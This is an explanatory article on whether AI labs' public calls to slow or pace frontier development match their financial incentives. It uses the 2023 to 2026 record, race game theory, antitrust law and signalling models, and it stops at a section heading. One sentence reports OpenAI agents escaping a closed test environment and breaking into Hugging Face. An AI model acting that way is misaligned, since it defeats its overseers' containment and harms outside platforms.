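# Why AI companies' public positions on slowing development may diverge from their financial incentives

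## What AI companies have said about slowing down

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. During 2026, the heads of most of these companies said publicly that development should slow down, or that governments and companies should at least gain the means to slow it. But these companies depend on staying ahead of one another. They sell access to their models, and they raise money on the expectation that the next model will be better than the last. People who hear a chief executive call for restraint therefore have reason to ask how financial incentives affect such statements.

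Companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far are usually called frontier labs. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta; and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI.

A lab begins a new model with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text and other data. This is usually the largest stage, and the lab pays for it long before customers pay to use the model. Further training then turns the model into a product that answers questions, writes code and carries out tasks. The lab earns revenue from inference, which means running the finished model for users. Proposals to slow down mostly concern training new models, so a lab that stopped training could keep selling its existing model, at least until a rival sold a better one.

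Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems, is the main reason slowing down became a topic again in 2026. In its full form, a system would design its own successor without people. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. They cautioned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, and that people still chose which problems to work on. According to Fortune (2026), some researchers hope that the same process will speed up alignment, the work of making AI systems follow human intentions and values, while many safety experts fear that alignment will fall behind. Recursive self-improvement is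 the danger that company leaders cite most often, but it also makes a lead more valuable, because a lab with a better model can use it to build the next one.

### What "slowing" can mean

Positions differ first in how much they would slow development. A pause halts the training of more capable models for a set time or until some condition is met. The best-known demand for one is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked for six months. In September 2025 the institute went much further and called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. This is close to asking the labs to stop, since the ban would last until there was strong public support for building such a system and broad scientific consensus that it could be safe.

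Pacing is a milder proposal, in which development continues at a deliberately limited rate so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress" and expected progress to keep looking fast. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin attributes the preference for pacing to a kind of fatalism in the industry. On this view, if someone will eventually build whatever people can build, an indefinite pause is impractical and the most one can hope for is to slow development somewhat.

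Positions differ just as much on who else has to slow. In a unilateral slowdown, one company slows whatever its rivals do. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports a small example from November 2026, when Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. In a conditional stance, a company says it is willing to slow only if others do, which was Anthropic's position in June. A coordinated slowdown rests on an agreement or a law. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, the legislators behind three state AI safety laws asked the labs to set up a pacing framework by mutual agreement. The 2023 letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly.

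"We support slowing" can mean outlawing a whole class of systems today, stopping once a company's rivals have provably stopped, or creating a way to slow down later without wanting anyone to slow yet. News headlines tend to obscure these differences. The full headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, also included the claim that the company "urges a global pause", though Anthropic had asked for the option of one. ABC7 San Francisco's headline *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) referred to a petition that did not ask any company to slow down.

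### The public record, 2023 to 2026

The open letter of March 2023 asked all labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to cover all key actors. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had said that "at some point" the most advanced efforts might need to limit the growth of computing power used for new models. The letter cited this statement and replied, "We agree. That point is now."

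The letter calling for a pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 gained more than 1,100 signatures within days and later more than 31,000. Signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who then ran the AI company Stability AI (Kahn, 2023). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign. In April, he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" and that OpenAI was not then training a successor to GPT-4 (SiliconANGLE, 2023). The pause would have stopped OpenAI from training a more powerful model while letting companies with weaker models catch up. That may have had nothing to do with who signed, but it shows that the same rule can affect companies differently.

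Two months later Altman did sign a statement from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) printed the full 22-word statement, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Several industry leaders who had not signed the March letter signed this one. The statement did not call for a pause, and its signatories made no commitments about their own pace of development.

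Anthropic reopened the question on 4 June 2026, when it became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Favaro and Clark argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause AI development. Anthropic expected to do so if other developers at or near the frontier did the same in a way outsiders could verify. They acknowledged that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. One lab could pause alone immediately, but they thought this would mostly change which company was ahead.

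PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* pointed out that less than a week earlier, Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public and closed a funding round at a valuation near $965 billion.

In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A week later, on 28 July, employees of several labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories that day, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. By the next day it had more than 1,200. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon.

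The signatories made a narrow request, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. They turned to a government because, they said, each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the text calls for neither a stop nor a pause. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause". Some did want more than the text requested. Leo Gao of OpenAI added the comment "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

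The statement came from employees, and the companies' own positions varied. Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development* reported that both companies backed it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, took the other side that same week and complained of a discourse "so filled with doom", even though Meta's chief scientist had signed. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprinted OpenAI's message of support, in which the company said it believed the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", nearly the same phrase it had used before the 2023 letter.

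In an essay published on Saturday 12 September, Amodei now argued that the labs must slow the rate at which their models improve. Three rivals replied within hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay went up, and Altman followed at half past twelve with "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, was slightly more reserved that evening: "The details need working through, but the direction is correct." Berkowitz writes that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk had signed the 2023 letter. None of the three replies, as Berkowitz quotes them, contained a date or a number, and Berkowitz leaves open whether the four men meant the same thing by "slow".

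Anthropic and OpenAI both published again on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced the training delay and proposed principles for legislation, but still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's co-founder Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Altman and Brockman want the labs to agree on the limits, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

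Both proposals fall well short of what some outsiders want. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) welcomed Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction. But Lifland, who thinks making the risk very small will take many years, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

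### How words and incentives can part

A company may call for slower development while benefiting from moving fast. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* describes two posts that OpenAI published on 6 September 2026. One reported that the company's researchers now got 3.1 days of machine work for every day they worked themselves. In the other, Pachocki argued that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed. OpenAI had released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, three days before the posts. Anthropic had shipped updates about every two weeks from January until its June appeal, by PYMNTS' count. Such cases raise more doubt about what the companies will do than about whether they are sincere. Martin observes that the leaders may honestly believe they should slow down and still face pressure from the stock market not to.

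A company may also say that it *cannot* slow down when it really means that slowing would cost it money. The "competitive pressure" cited in the July statement is real, but it is also a convenient justification. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a lab that slowed alone would let a more reckless rival take the lead or would only lose some customers. Anthropic's argument that a lone pause accomplishes little may well be correct, but it also gives the company a reason to carry on. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged this reasoning on the night of 12 September by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that the appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape rules or regulators to serve the regulated industry.

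Sacks's charge describes a different case, in which a company calls for slowing because the call benefits it financially. New rules may burden smaller competitors more than the company that proposed them, and warnings about a product's power can also advertise it. Berkowitz suggests another motive, which is that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. Huxiu's *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (2026), a Chinese feature on Anthropic, reports its opponents' view that the company talks about principles while thinking about business, and uses safety to squeeze out competitors. The feature also reports that Anthropic lost a $200 million Pentagon contract because it insisted on limits to the use of its models, which does not fit that view well. In *Thoughts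 on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), Robert O'Callahan, who signed the July statement, answered such suspicions by saying that every signatory O'Callahan knew was sincere. This is some evidence about those colleagues, but weaker evidence about why a company's executives and lawyers chose to back the text.

The same statement can fit more than one of these descriptions. "We need to pace the frontier" conflicts with OpenAI's commercial interest if OpenAI is to slow alone, but may serve that interest if every rival slows too or if the likely alternative is a ban. Whether a statement is costly or profitable for the speaker therefore depends on which kind of slowing the speaker has endorsed and on the company's position in the race at the time.

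A motive does not show that a claim is false. Whether AI systems that build their successors could escape human control depends on the systems, not on whether the people warning about them own shares. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) addresses that question by arguing that, three years after the first pause letter, humans are still here and US unemployment stands at 4.3%. This is thin evidence about systems that do not exist yet, but it responds to Anthropic's claim, whereas the charge of regulatory capture questions Anthropic's motives. A financial motive is a reason to give less weight to a speaker's unsupported word, and that applies equally to Zuckerberg, who also sells AI and sees no need to slow down.

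## Theory of races: why a company may want everyone to slow but not slow alone

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows how a company could be sincere in asking all its rivals to slow down while it keeps racing. When asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, Hassabis answered "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why coordination is so hard if both men want it.

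### Two companies, two games

Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race, and each scores every outcome by everything it cares about, including profit and the risk of a disaster. The table gives one company's scores, and the rival's are the same with the roles reversed.

| Company | Rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slows | 3 | 3 |
| Slows | Races | 0 | 0 |
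| Races | Slows | 4 | 2.5 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the company does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if the rival slows, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. The same is true for the rival, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 from both slowing. Promises to slow do not help unless they are enforced, because each company gains by breaking its promise once the other has slowed. A fine of more than 1 for racing while the other slows would reduce that payoff from 4 to less than 3.

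The stag hunt differs in one payoff. Racing while the rival slows now earns 2.5, less than the 3 each company gets if both slow. If the rival races, racing still earns 2 and slowing earns 0. Both slowing and both racing are therefore stable, and each company needs assurance that the other will slow. If a company thinks its rival will slow with probability *p*, slowing earns it 3*p* on average and racing earns 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so it should slow only if *p* is above 0.8. A company that is 70% sure its rival will slow should race, even if it would keep its own side of an agreement.

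A company that says it would slow down if its rivals did may still race in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, so an outsider who sees only a public statement and a training run cannot tell which game the company thinks it is playing. Once rivals had verifiably slowed, a company in a stag hunt would slow too, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would keep racing unless someone could punish it.

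*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identified five factors that make cooperation more likely, each of which corresponds to a number in this example. Companies have more reason to cooperate when they trust each other more (a higher *p*), gain more from slowing together (the 3), lose less if the other side cheats (the 0), gain less by cheating (the 4 or 2.5), or expect worse from a race between them (the 2). Raising the 0 to 1 in the stag hunt, for example, lowers the confidence a company needs from 80% to 67%. The paper, whose three authors then worked at OpenAI, assumed that companies seek only profit as a worst case. It also noted that companies can cooperate more easily when they deal with each other repeatedly than when they choose only once, because they can build trust and retaliate.

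The risk of disaster largely determines whether racing alone is worth 4 or 2.5. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong forum post, calculates how high the risk must be for building superintelligence alone to be worse than nobody building it. Let *W* be the value of winning safely, *D* the loss in a disaster and *p* now the probability that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it. If nobody builds it, everyone gets 0. Building it alone is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, which falls below 0 once *p* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt at a risk of 10%. Amodei and Musk have both given estimates at least that high.

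The result depends heavily on the ratio of nine. One commenter objected that superintelligence could let an individual leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age, so the prize might seem almost as large as the loss, and the switch would then come near 50%. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which concerns artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), challenges the prisoner's dilemma on different grounds, arguing that people overestimate the benefits of racing and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

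### How competition erodes safety

Real companies choose how careful to be, as well as whether to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of that choice. Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and picks a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s*, using the winner's own safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

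In the first kind of race, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Each extra win is worth *s* × *e*, the chance that the project succeeds times how much the team minds losing. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. It stops cutting when the gain equals the expected loss from this risk, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at total safety if that formula gives more than 1.

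With two teams and both *μ* and *e* equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, it ends in disaster 80% of the time. In the two-team race, halving the enmity, *e*, removes the risk completely.

The teams gain nothing when both cut safety equally. Each still wins half the time, but half of those wins end in disaster, so a team's expected score is 0.25. If a rule held both to total safety, each would get 0.5. A team that adopted total safety alone would win one race in eight and get 0.125. So a team that cares only about its own score should campaign for a rule that binds everyone, but refuse to adopt total safety alone.

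Knowledge about capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster when *e* is 1 and *μ* is 2, so that skill matters more than in the example above:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak compensates by cutting safety. When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows, so closer races are more dangerous. But if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk, because the winner is then likely to be a strong team that had no need to cut safety.

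### When rivals can watch and respond

The teams in that model choose once and cannot react to each other. The conclusion about information changes when they can. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two profit-maximizing firms continually adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

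When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is moderate, they may either both race or both keep to a safe pace, and both outcomes are stable, as in a stag hunt. Each firm keeps to the safe pace because it expects its rival to race as soon as the rival notices any departure. When the danger is high enough, it is no longer stable for both firms to race, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never slows.

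That threat works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. Labs test and use models internally before releasing them, so a firm can build a lead before its rival notices, and the longer this lag, the larger the lead. When the danger is moderate, pacing breaks down once the lag passes a certain length. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten it. So although information is harmful when it only tells a team how close its rival is, it is useful when it lets companies detect cheating.

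Firms may still fail to cooperate even when they can see whether a rival has stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, and each firm suspects that its rival is a type that never stops. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster. Faster detection can even make things worse at first, because it tempts each firm to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped.

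*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) found that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching the goal has negative expected value for them.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one company could reduce the risk of catastrophe by slowing down alone. Its model covers the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists. Three racing labs put 50% of their computing power into making models more capable, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%. If one lab adopted that pace alone, its rivals would cut the share of computing power they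 spend on capabilities only from 50% to 35%. The risk would fall to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction under the common rule.

These figures are illustrative, since Gan borrowed the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and adjusted the model so that the labs would race at 50%. But the model helps explain why audits alone may not slow anyone. On 29 September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Under such an accord, each lab in Gan's model would gain as much from speeding up as before, and when safety improved, the labs would use part of the improvement to race faster.

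### Leaders, followers and outsiders

Companies at different places in the race want different kinds of slowing. Suppose a market is worth 10 a year, with 6 going to the leader and 4 to the follower. If the race continues, there is a 40% chance that they swap places, so continuing is worth an average of 5.2 a year to the leader and 4.8 to the follower. Under a freeze at present rankings, the leader gains 0.8 and the follower loses 0.8. If the freeze also removes a danger, and removing it is worth 1 a year to each company, both should accept, but the leader gains 1.8 and the follower only 0.2. If removing the danger is worth only 0.5 to each, the follower loses 0.3 and should refuse.

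A ceiling on capability, like the one in the 2023 letter, instead favours companies that are behind. Two companies can therefore both say they support slowing but want incompatible rules.

Fudenberg and Koh's pacing arrangement also favours the follower, because the leader paces itself or pauses while the follower runs at full speed until it catches up. If safety research is too far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing and protect its lead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end, and falling behind pushed them towards unsafe choices. The data did not support the difference between risk levels that the researchers had planned to test, which suggests that position in the race may affect behaviour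 more than the size of the danger does.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leading and a lagging country. When the two are nearly level and do not fear a catastrophe enough, racing is the only stable outcome. When one is well ahead, it may choose to pause while the other races to overtake it. If both fear a catastrophe enough, each pauses out of self-interest. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a halt, but readers can check the result against the stated assumptions, including a 15% chance of catastrophe from racing.

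A rival outside the agreement can make it worse than racing for the companies inside. If two American companies slow down and a Chinese company catches up, each American company might get 1.5 instead of 3. That is less than the 2 they get from racing, so neither would want the agreement. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Amodei accepts that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits pacing among democracies. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his November essay as putting the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. On this view, the lead limits how long American companies can slow down.

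An agreement that includes the outsider can become harder to sustain over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a pause between two countries while computing power keeps growing, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly restarts can reach the frontier. In one example, with a 12-month window for the leader, voluntary cooperation can last until month 18.9, far short of the five-year pause in a plan by the AI Futures Project. A leader that pauses alone is somewhat better placed than its lead suggests, because the follower has less to learn from it as the gap closes.

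### "If we stop, someone less careful wins"

Labs also defend racing on moral grounds, saying that a less careful company would win if they stopped. Commenting on StanislavKrym's post, the LessWrong user RogerDearnaley put numbers on this argument. If the chance of a good outcome is 0.8 when the careful company leads and 0.6 when a rival does, then stopping alone seems to make a good outcome less likely.

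However, the company cannot be sure of leading. If it leads with probability *q*, staying in the race gives a good outcome with probability 0.8*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*), or 0.6 + 0.2*q*. Stopping gives 0.6. On these assumptions, staying is always better, but for one of three equal competitors it raises the probability only from 0.60 to 0.67. If a coordinated slowdown would raise it to 0.9, the company should prefer that to either staying in the race or stopping alone. It can then consistently ask everyone to slow while refusing to stop alone.

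This calculation assumes that the other companies would be just as fast and dangerous without the careful one. But a strong competitor gives its rivals a reason to hurry, and they learn from its products what is possible. Suppose its participation lowers the probability of a good outcome by *d*, whoever wins. Stopping is then better whenever *d* is larger than 0.2*q*. If *d* is 0.1, the two probabilities fall to 0.7 and 0.5, and for one of three equal competitors, the probability of a good outcome is 0.57 if it stays and 0.60 if it stops. Staying would be better only if the company had more than an even chance of leading.

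Nobody has measured *d*, and estimates differ because models make different assumptions about where the danger comes from. Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's safety, so a company that drops out removes no danger of its own. Gan assumes that a catastrophe at any lab harms everyone. In that model, one lab's restraint lowers the risk by 18 points. By Gan's formula, about 14 of those points come from the lab's own systems no longer adding danger, and only about 4 come from rivals slowing down. This is a serious objection to the argument for staying in the race, although Gan treats all labs as equally careful and so leaves out the advantage that the careful company claims. Staying could also do good if it leads to the "race to the top" that Anthropic hopes for, in which rivals copy its safety practices. That would raise the 0.6.

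The 0.8 and the 0.6 are also the company's own estimates. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, observes that each lab may believe it is more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should keep going. If two labs each give themselves 0.8 and the other 0.6, both will race, even though at least one of them is wrong. The argument against slowing alone is weakest for a company that is well ahead, because a delay shorter than its lead hardly changes its chance of winning.

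### Competition law

Companies that want to slow down together may not be legally free to agree to it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds outright, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead warns that a joint pause has this form, since rivals would be promising each other not to develop and release products.

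Courts may not accept safety as a defence for an agreement between labs to slow down. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition endangered the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence as an attack on the "basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might treat catastrophic risks from AI more leniently, but a lab's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

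The payoff table shows companies getting 3 instead of 2 by slowing together, but not where the extra 1 comes from. It might come from a lower risk of disaster or simply from weaker competition, with companies spending less on new models and charging more for old ones. The second possibility makes agreements to slow together legally suspect. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, which companies would like to end together but which benefits their customers.

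The legal risk of a pause depends on how it is organized. According to Felstead, a company that decides on its own to pause under public pressure faces little risk, because it has made no agreement. If each lab signed a separate contract with a shared auditor, who would test models and trigger pauses, the arrangement would be easier to defend than a direct agreement between labs, but still risky. The commitments, verification and penalties that make a pause effective would also prove in court that an agreement existed. So the law interferes most with the enforcement that companies need to escape a prisoner's dilemma.

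There is little official guidance on collaboration between competitors. American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* reports that the US competition agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and have since asked for comments on a replacement. Competitors still have some room to cooperate, since Gan notes that the Justice Department weighs the benefits and harms of qualifying joint ventures and technical standards instead of condemning them outright.

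Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a law ordering all of them to stop are not conspiring. Labs therefore have a legitimate reason to appeal to governments, as their employees did in July, and to hesitate over the mutual agreement that the state legislators requested in September. This reasoning does not justify refusing steps that each lab could take alone.

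## Theory of signals: when a statement by an interested party is evidence

Companies in a stag hunt and companies in a prisoner's dilemma can make the same public appeal for everyone to slow down, so a listener has to judge how strong the appeal is as evidence. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s with models in which a speaker knows something the listener does not and may have a reason to mislead.

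### What cheap talk can convey

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. Cheap talk can still be informative. If the speaker and listener want the same outcome, the speaker can tell the whole truth and the listener can believe it, as when a passenger gives a taxi driver an address. If their interests are directly opposed, the listener should ignore the statement. The economist Thomas Schelling noted this contrast in 1960, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare.

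*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) covers the cases between these extremes. As a simple case of its model, suppose the danger from AI is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and only the company knows it. The government wants the strictness of its rules to equal the danger. The company also wants stricter rules when the danger is greater, but because it bears part of their cost, it always prefers a strictness 0.1 lower than the government does.

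Exact figures cannot be credible here. If the government believed them, a company that knew the danger was 0.6 would report 0.5. The government would learn to add 0.1, the company would subtract more, and the figures would no longer convey the danger.

But the company can honestly choose between two vague messages. Suppose it calls the danger "low" below 0.7 and "high" above 0.7. The government then sets strictness at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.35 for "low" and 0.85 for "high". At a danger of exactly 0.7, the company would like a strictness of 0.6, which is equally far from both. It prefers 0.35 when the danger is lower and 0.85 when the danger is higher, so it has no reason to lie.

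If *b* is the gap between the two sides' preferences, the boundary lies at 0.5 + 2*b*. Once the gap reaches 0.25, the company would call every danger "low", and the government would learn nothing from the word. With smaller gaps the company can use more messages, up to the largest whole number *N* for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1, which is two messages at a gap of 0.1, three at 0.05 and seven at 0.01.

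The direction of the gap matters as much as its size. Suppose strict rules would burden the company's rivals, so it prefers a strictness 0.1 higher than the government does. The boundary then moves to 0.3, and "high" covers 0.3 to 1, with an average of 0.65. The same warning therefore justifies an estimate of 0.85 from a company that wants looser rules than the government does, but 0.65 from one that wants stricter rules.

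Altman's "we need to pace the frontier" is coarse in this sense because it gives no date or number. In the model, a speaker whose interests partly match the public's can be believed only in vague terms, which suggests that vagueness alone does not prove dishonesty. But the model assumes that the company knows the true danger and that the government knows the company's bias. AI companies are themselves unsure of the danger, and critics disagree about the direction of the companies' bias.

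### What makes a signal costly

A speaker can make words more credible by giving something up. Kartik (2005), in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, builds on earlier work showing that letting a speaker visibly destroy money while sending a message makes possible outcomes that words alone cannot support. But this adds credibility only if an insincere speaker would refuse to make the same sacrifice.

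*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives a precise condition for when a signal is evidence. Some job applicants are worth 2 to an employer and others 1, but the employer can't tell them apart. An education of level *y* costs the less productive applicants *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a level *y*\* and 1 to everyone else, so reaching it raises an applicant's pay by 1. Less productive applicants won't seek that education if *y*\* is above 1, and more productive ones will if *y*\*/2 is below 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, whereas everyone would meet a requirement of 0.8 and nobody would meet one of 2.5.

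In Spence's model, education works as a signal because it costs productive people less. If the cost were the same for everyone, all applicants would make the same choice, however high it was. Spence counts psychological costs as well as money, so the idea can apply to companies that care about safety to different degrees.

Suppose delaying a model would cost any company $3 billion in revenue and earn it trust worth $2 billion from customers and regulators. A company that cares only about money would refuse, because it would lose $1 billion overall. A company that also values the reduced danger at $2 billion would delay, because it would come out $1 billion ahead. Outsiders could therefore tell the two apart by whether they delayed. If the trust were worth $4 billion, both would delay, and outsiders would learn nothing about their concern for safety. Outsiders would also learn nothing if both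 companies had to wait anyway because they were short of computing chips.

Spence's job applicants look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. The heads of AI companies speak in public often, and people may trust a company less after it breaks its word. Making a promise therefore carries some risk for the company, provided that people remember the promise and notice if the company breaks it.

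### How far a statement should move an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a signal should change an observer's estimate. Suppose 300 of 1,000 companies would accept a real loss to slow down. An observer who knows only this gives any one of the 1,000 a 30% chance of being willing.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 AI companies are willing to slow development. If 90% of the willing companies publicly call for slowing, and 60% of the others do too because it makes them look responsible, then 270 willing companies and 420 unwilling ones make the statement. A company that makes it has about a 39% chance of being willing. Suppose also that 50% of the willing companies take an expensive step, such as holding back a finished model, and only 5% of the others do. Then 150 willing companies and 35 unwilling ones take the step, so a company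 that takes it has about an 81% chance of being willing.

| Evidence | Willing companies | Other companies | Chance that the company is willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 30% |
| Calls for slowing | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| Stays silent | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Takes the expensive step | 50% | 5% | 81% |
| Does not take it | 50% | 95% | 18% |

These percentages are invented, but the comparison holds more generally. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the rates for willing and unwilling companies, which is 1.5 for the statement and 10 for the step. The statement is weak evidence because most companies in both groups make it. The step is strong evidence even though half of the willing companies never take it. If good publicity led 30% of the unwilling companies to take the step as well, the probability that a company taking it is willing would fall from 81% to 42%.

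In this example, silence is more informative than the statement, since few willing companies stay silent. Repeating the statement adds little, because whatever led an unwilling company to make it once would probably lead it to do so again. An observer who mistakenly treated five speeches by the same chief executive as independent evidence would raise the estimated probability that the company is willing from 30% to 76%.

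The rates can also change over time. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists three things that affect what a signal of good intentions means: how easily someone can fake it, the context, and how its meaning shifts as people respond to bad incentives. Once several rivals have called for restraint, a company that stays silent looks careless, so more unwilling companies do the same. If 85% of unwilling companies made the statement instead of 60%, the statement would raise the estimate only from 30% to 31%. By this reasoning, Anthropic's appeal in June 2026, when no other frontier lab had made one, was better evidence than the agreement its rivals expressed within hours in September.

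### *Decoding Intentions* and the dispute at OpenAI

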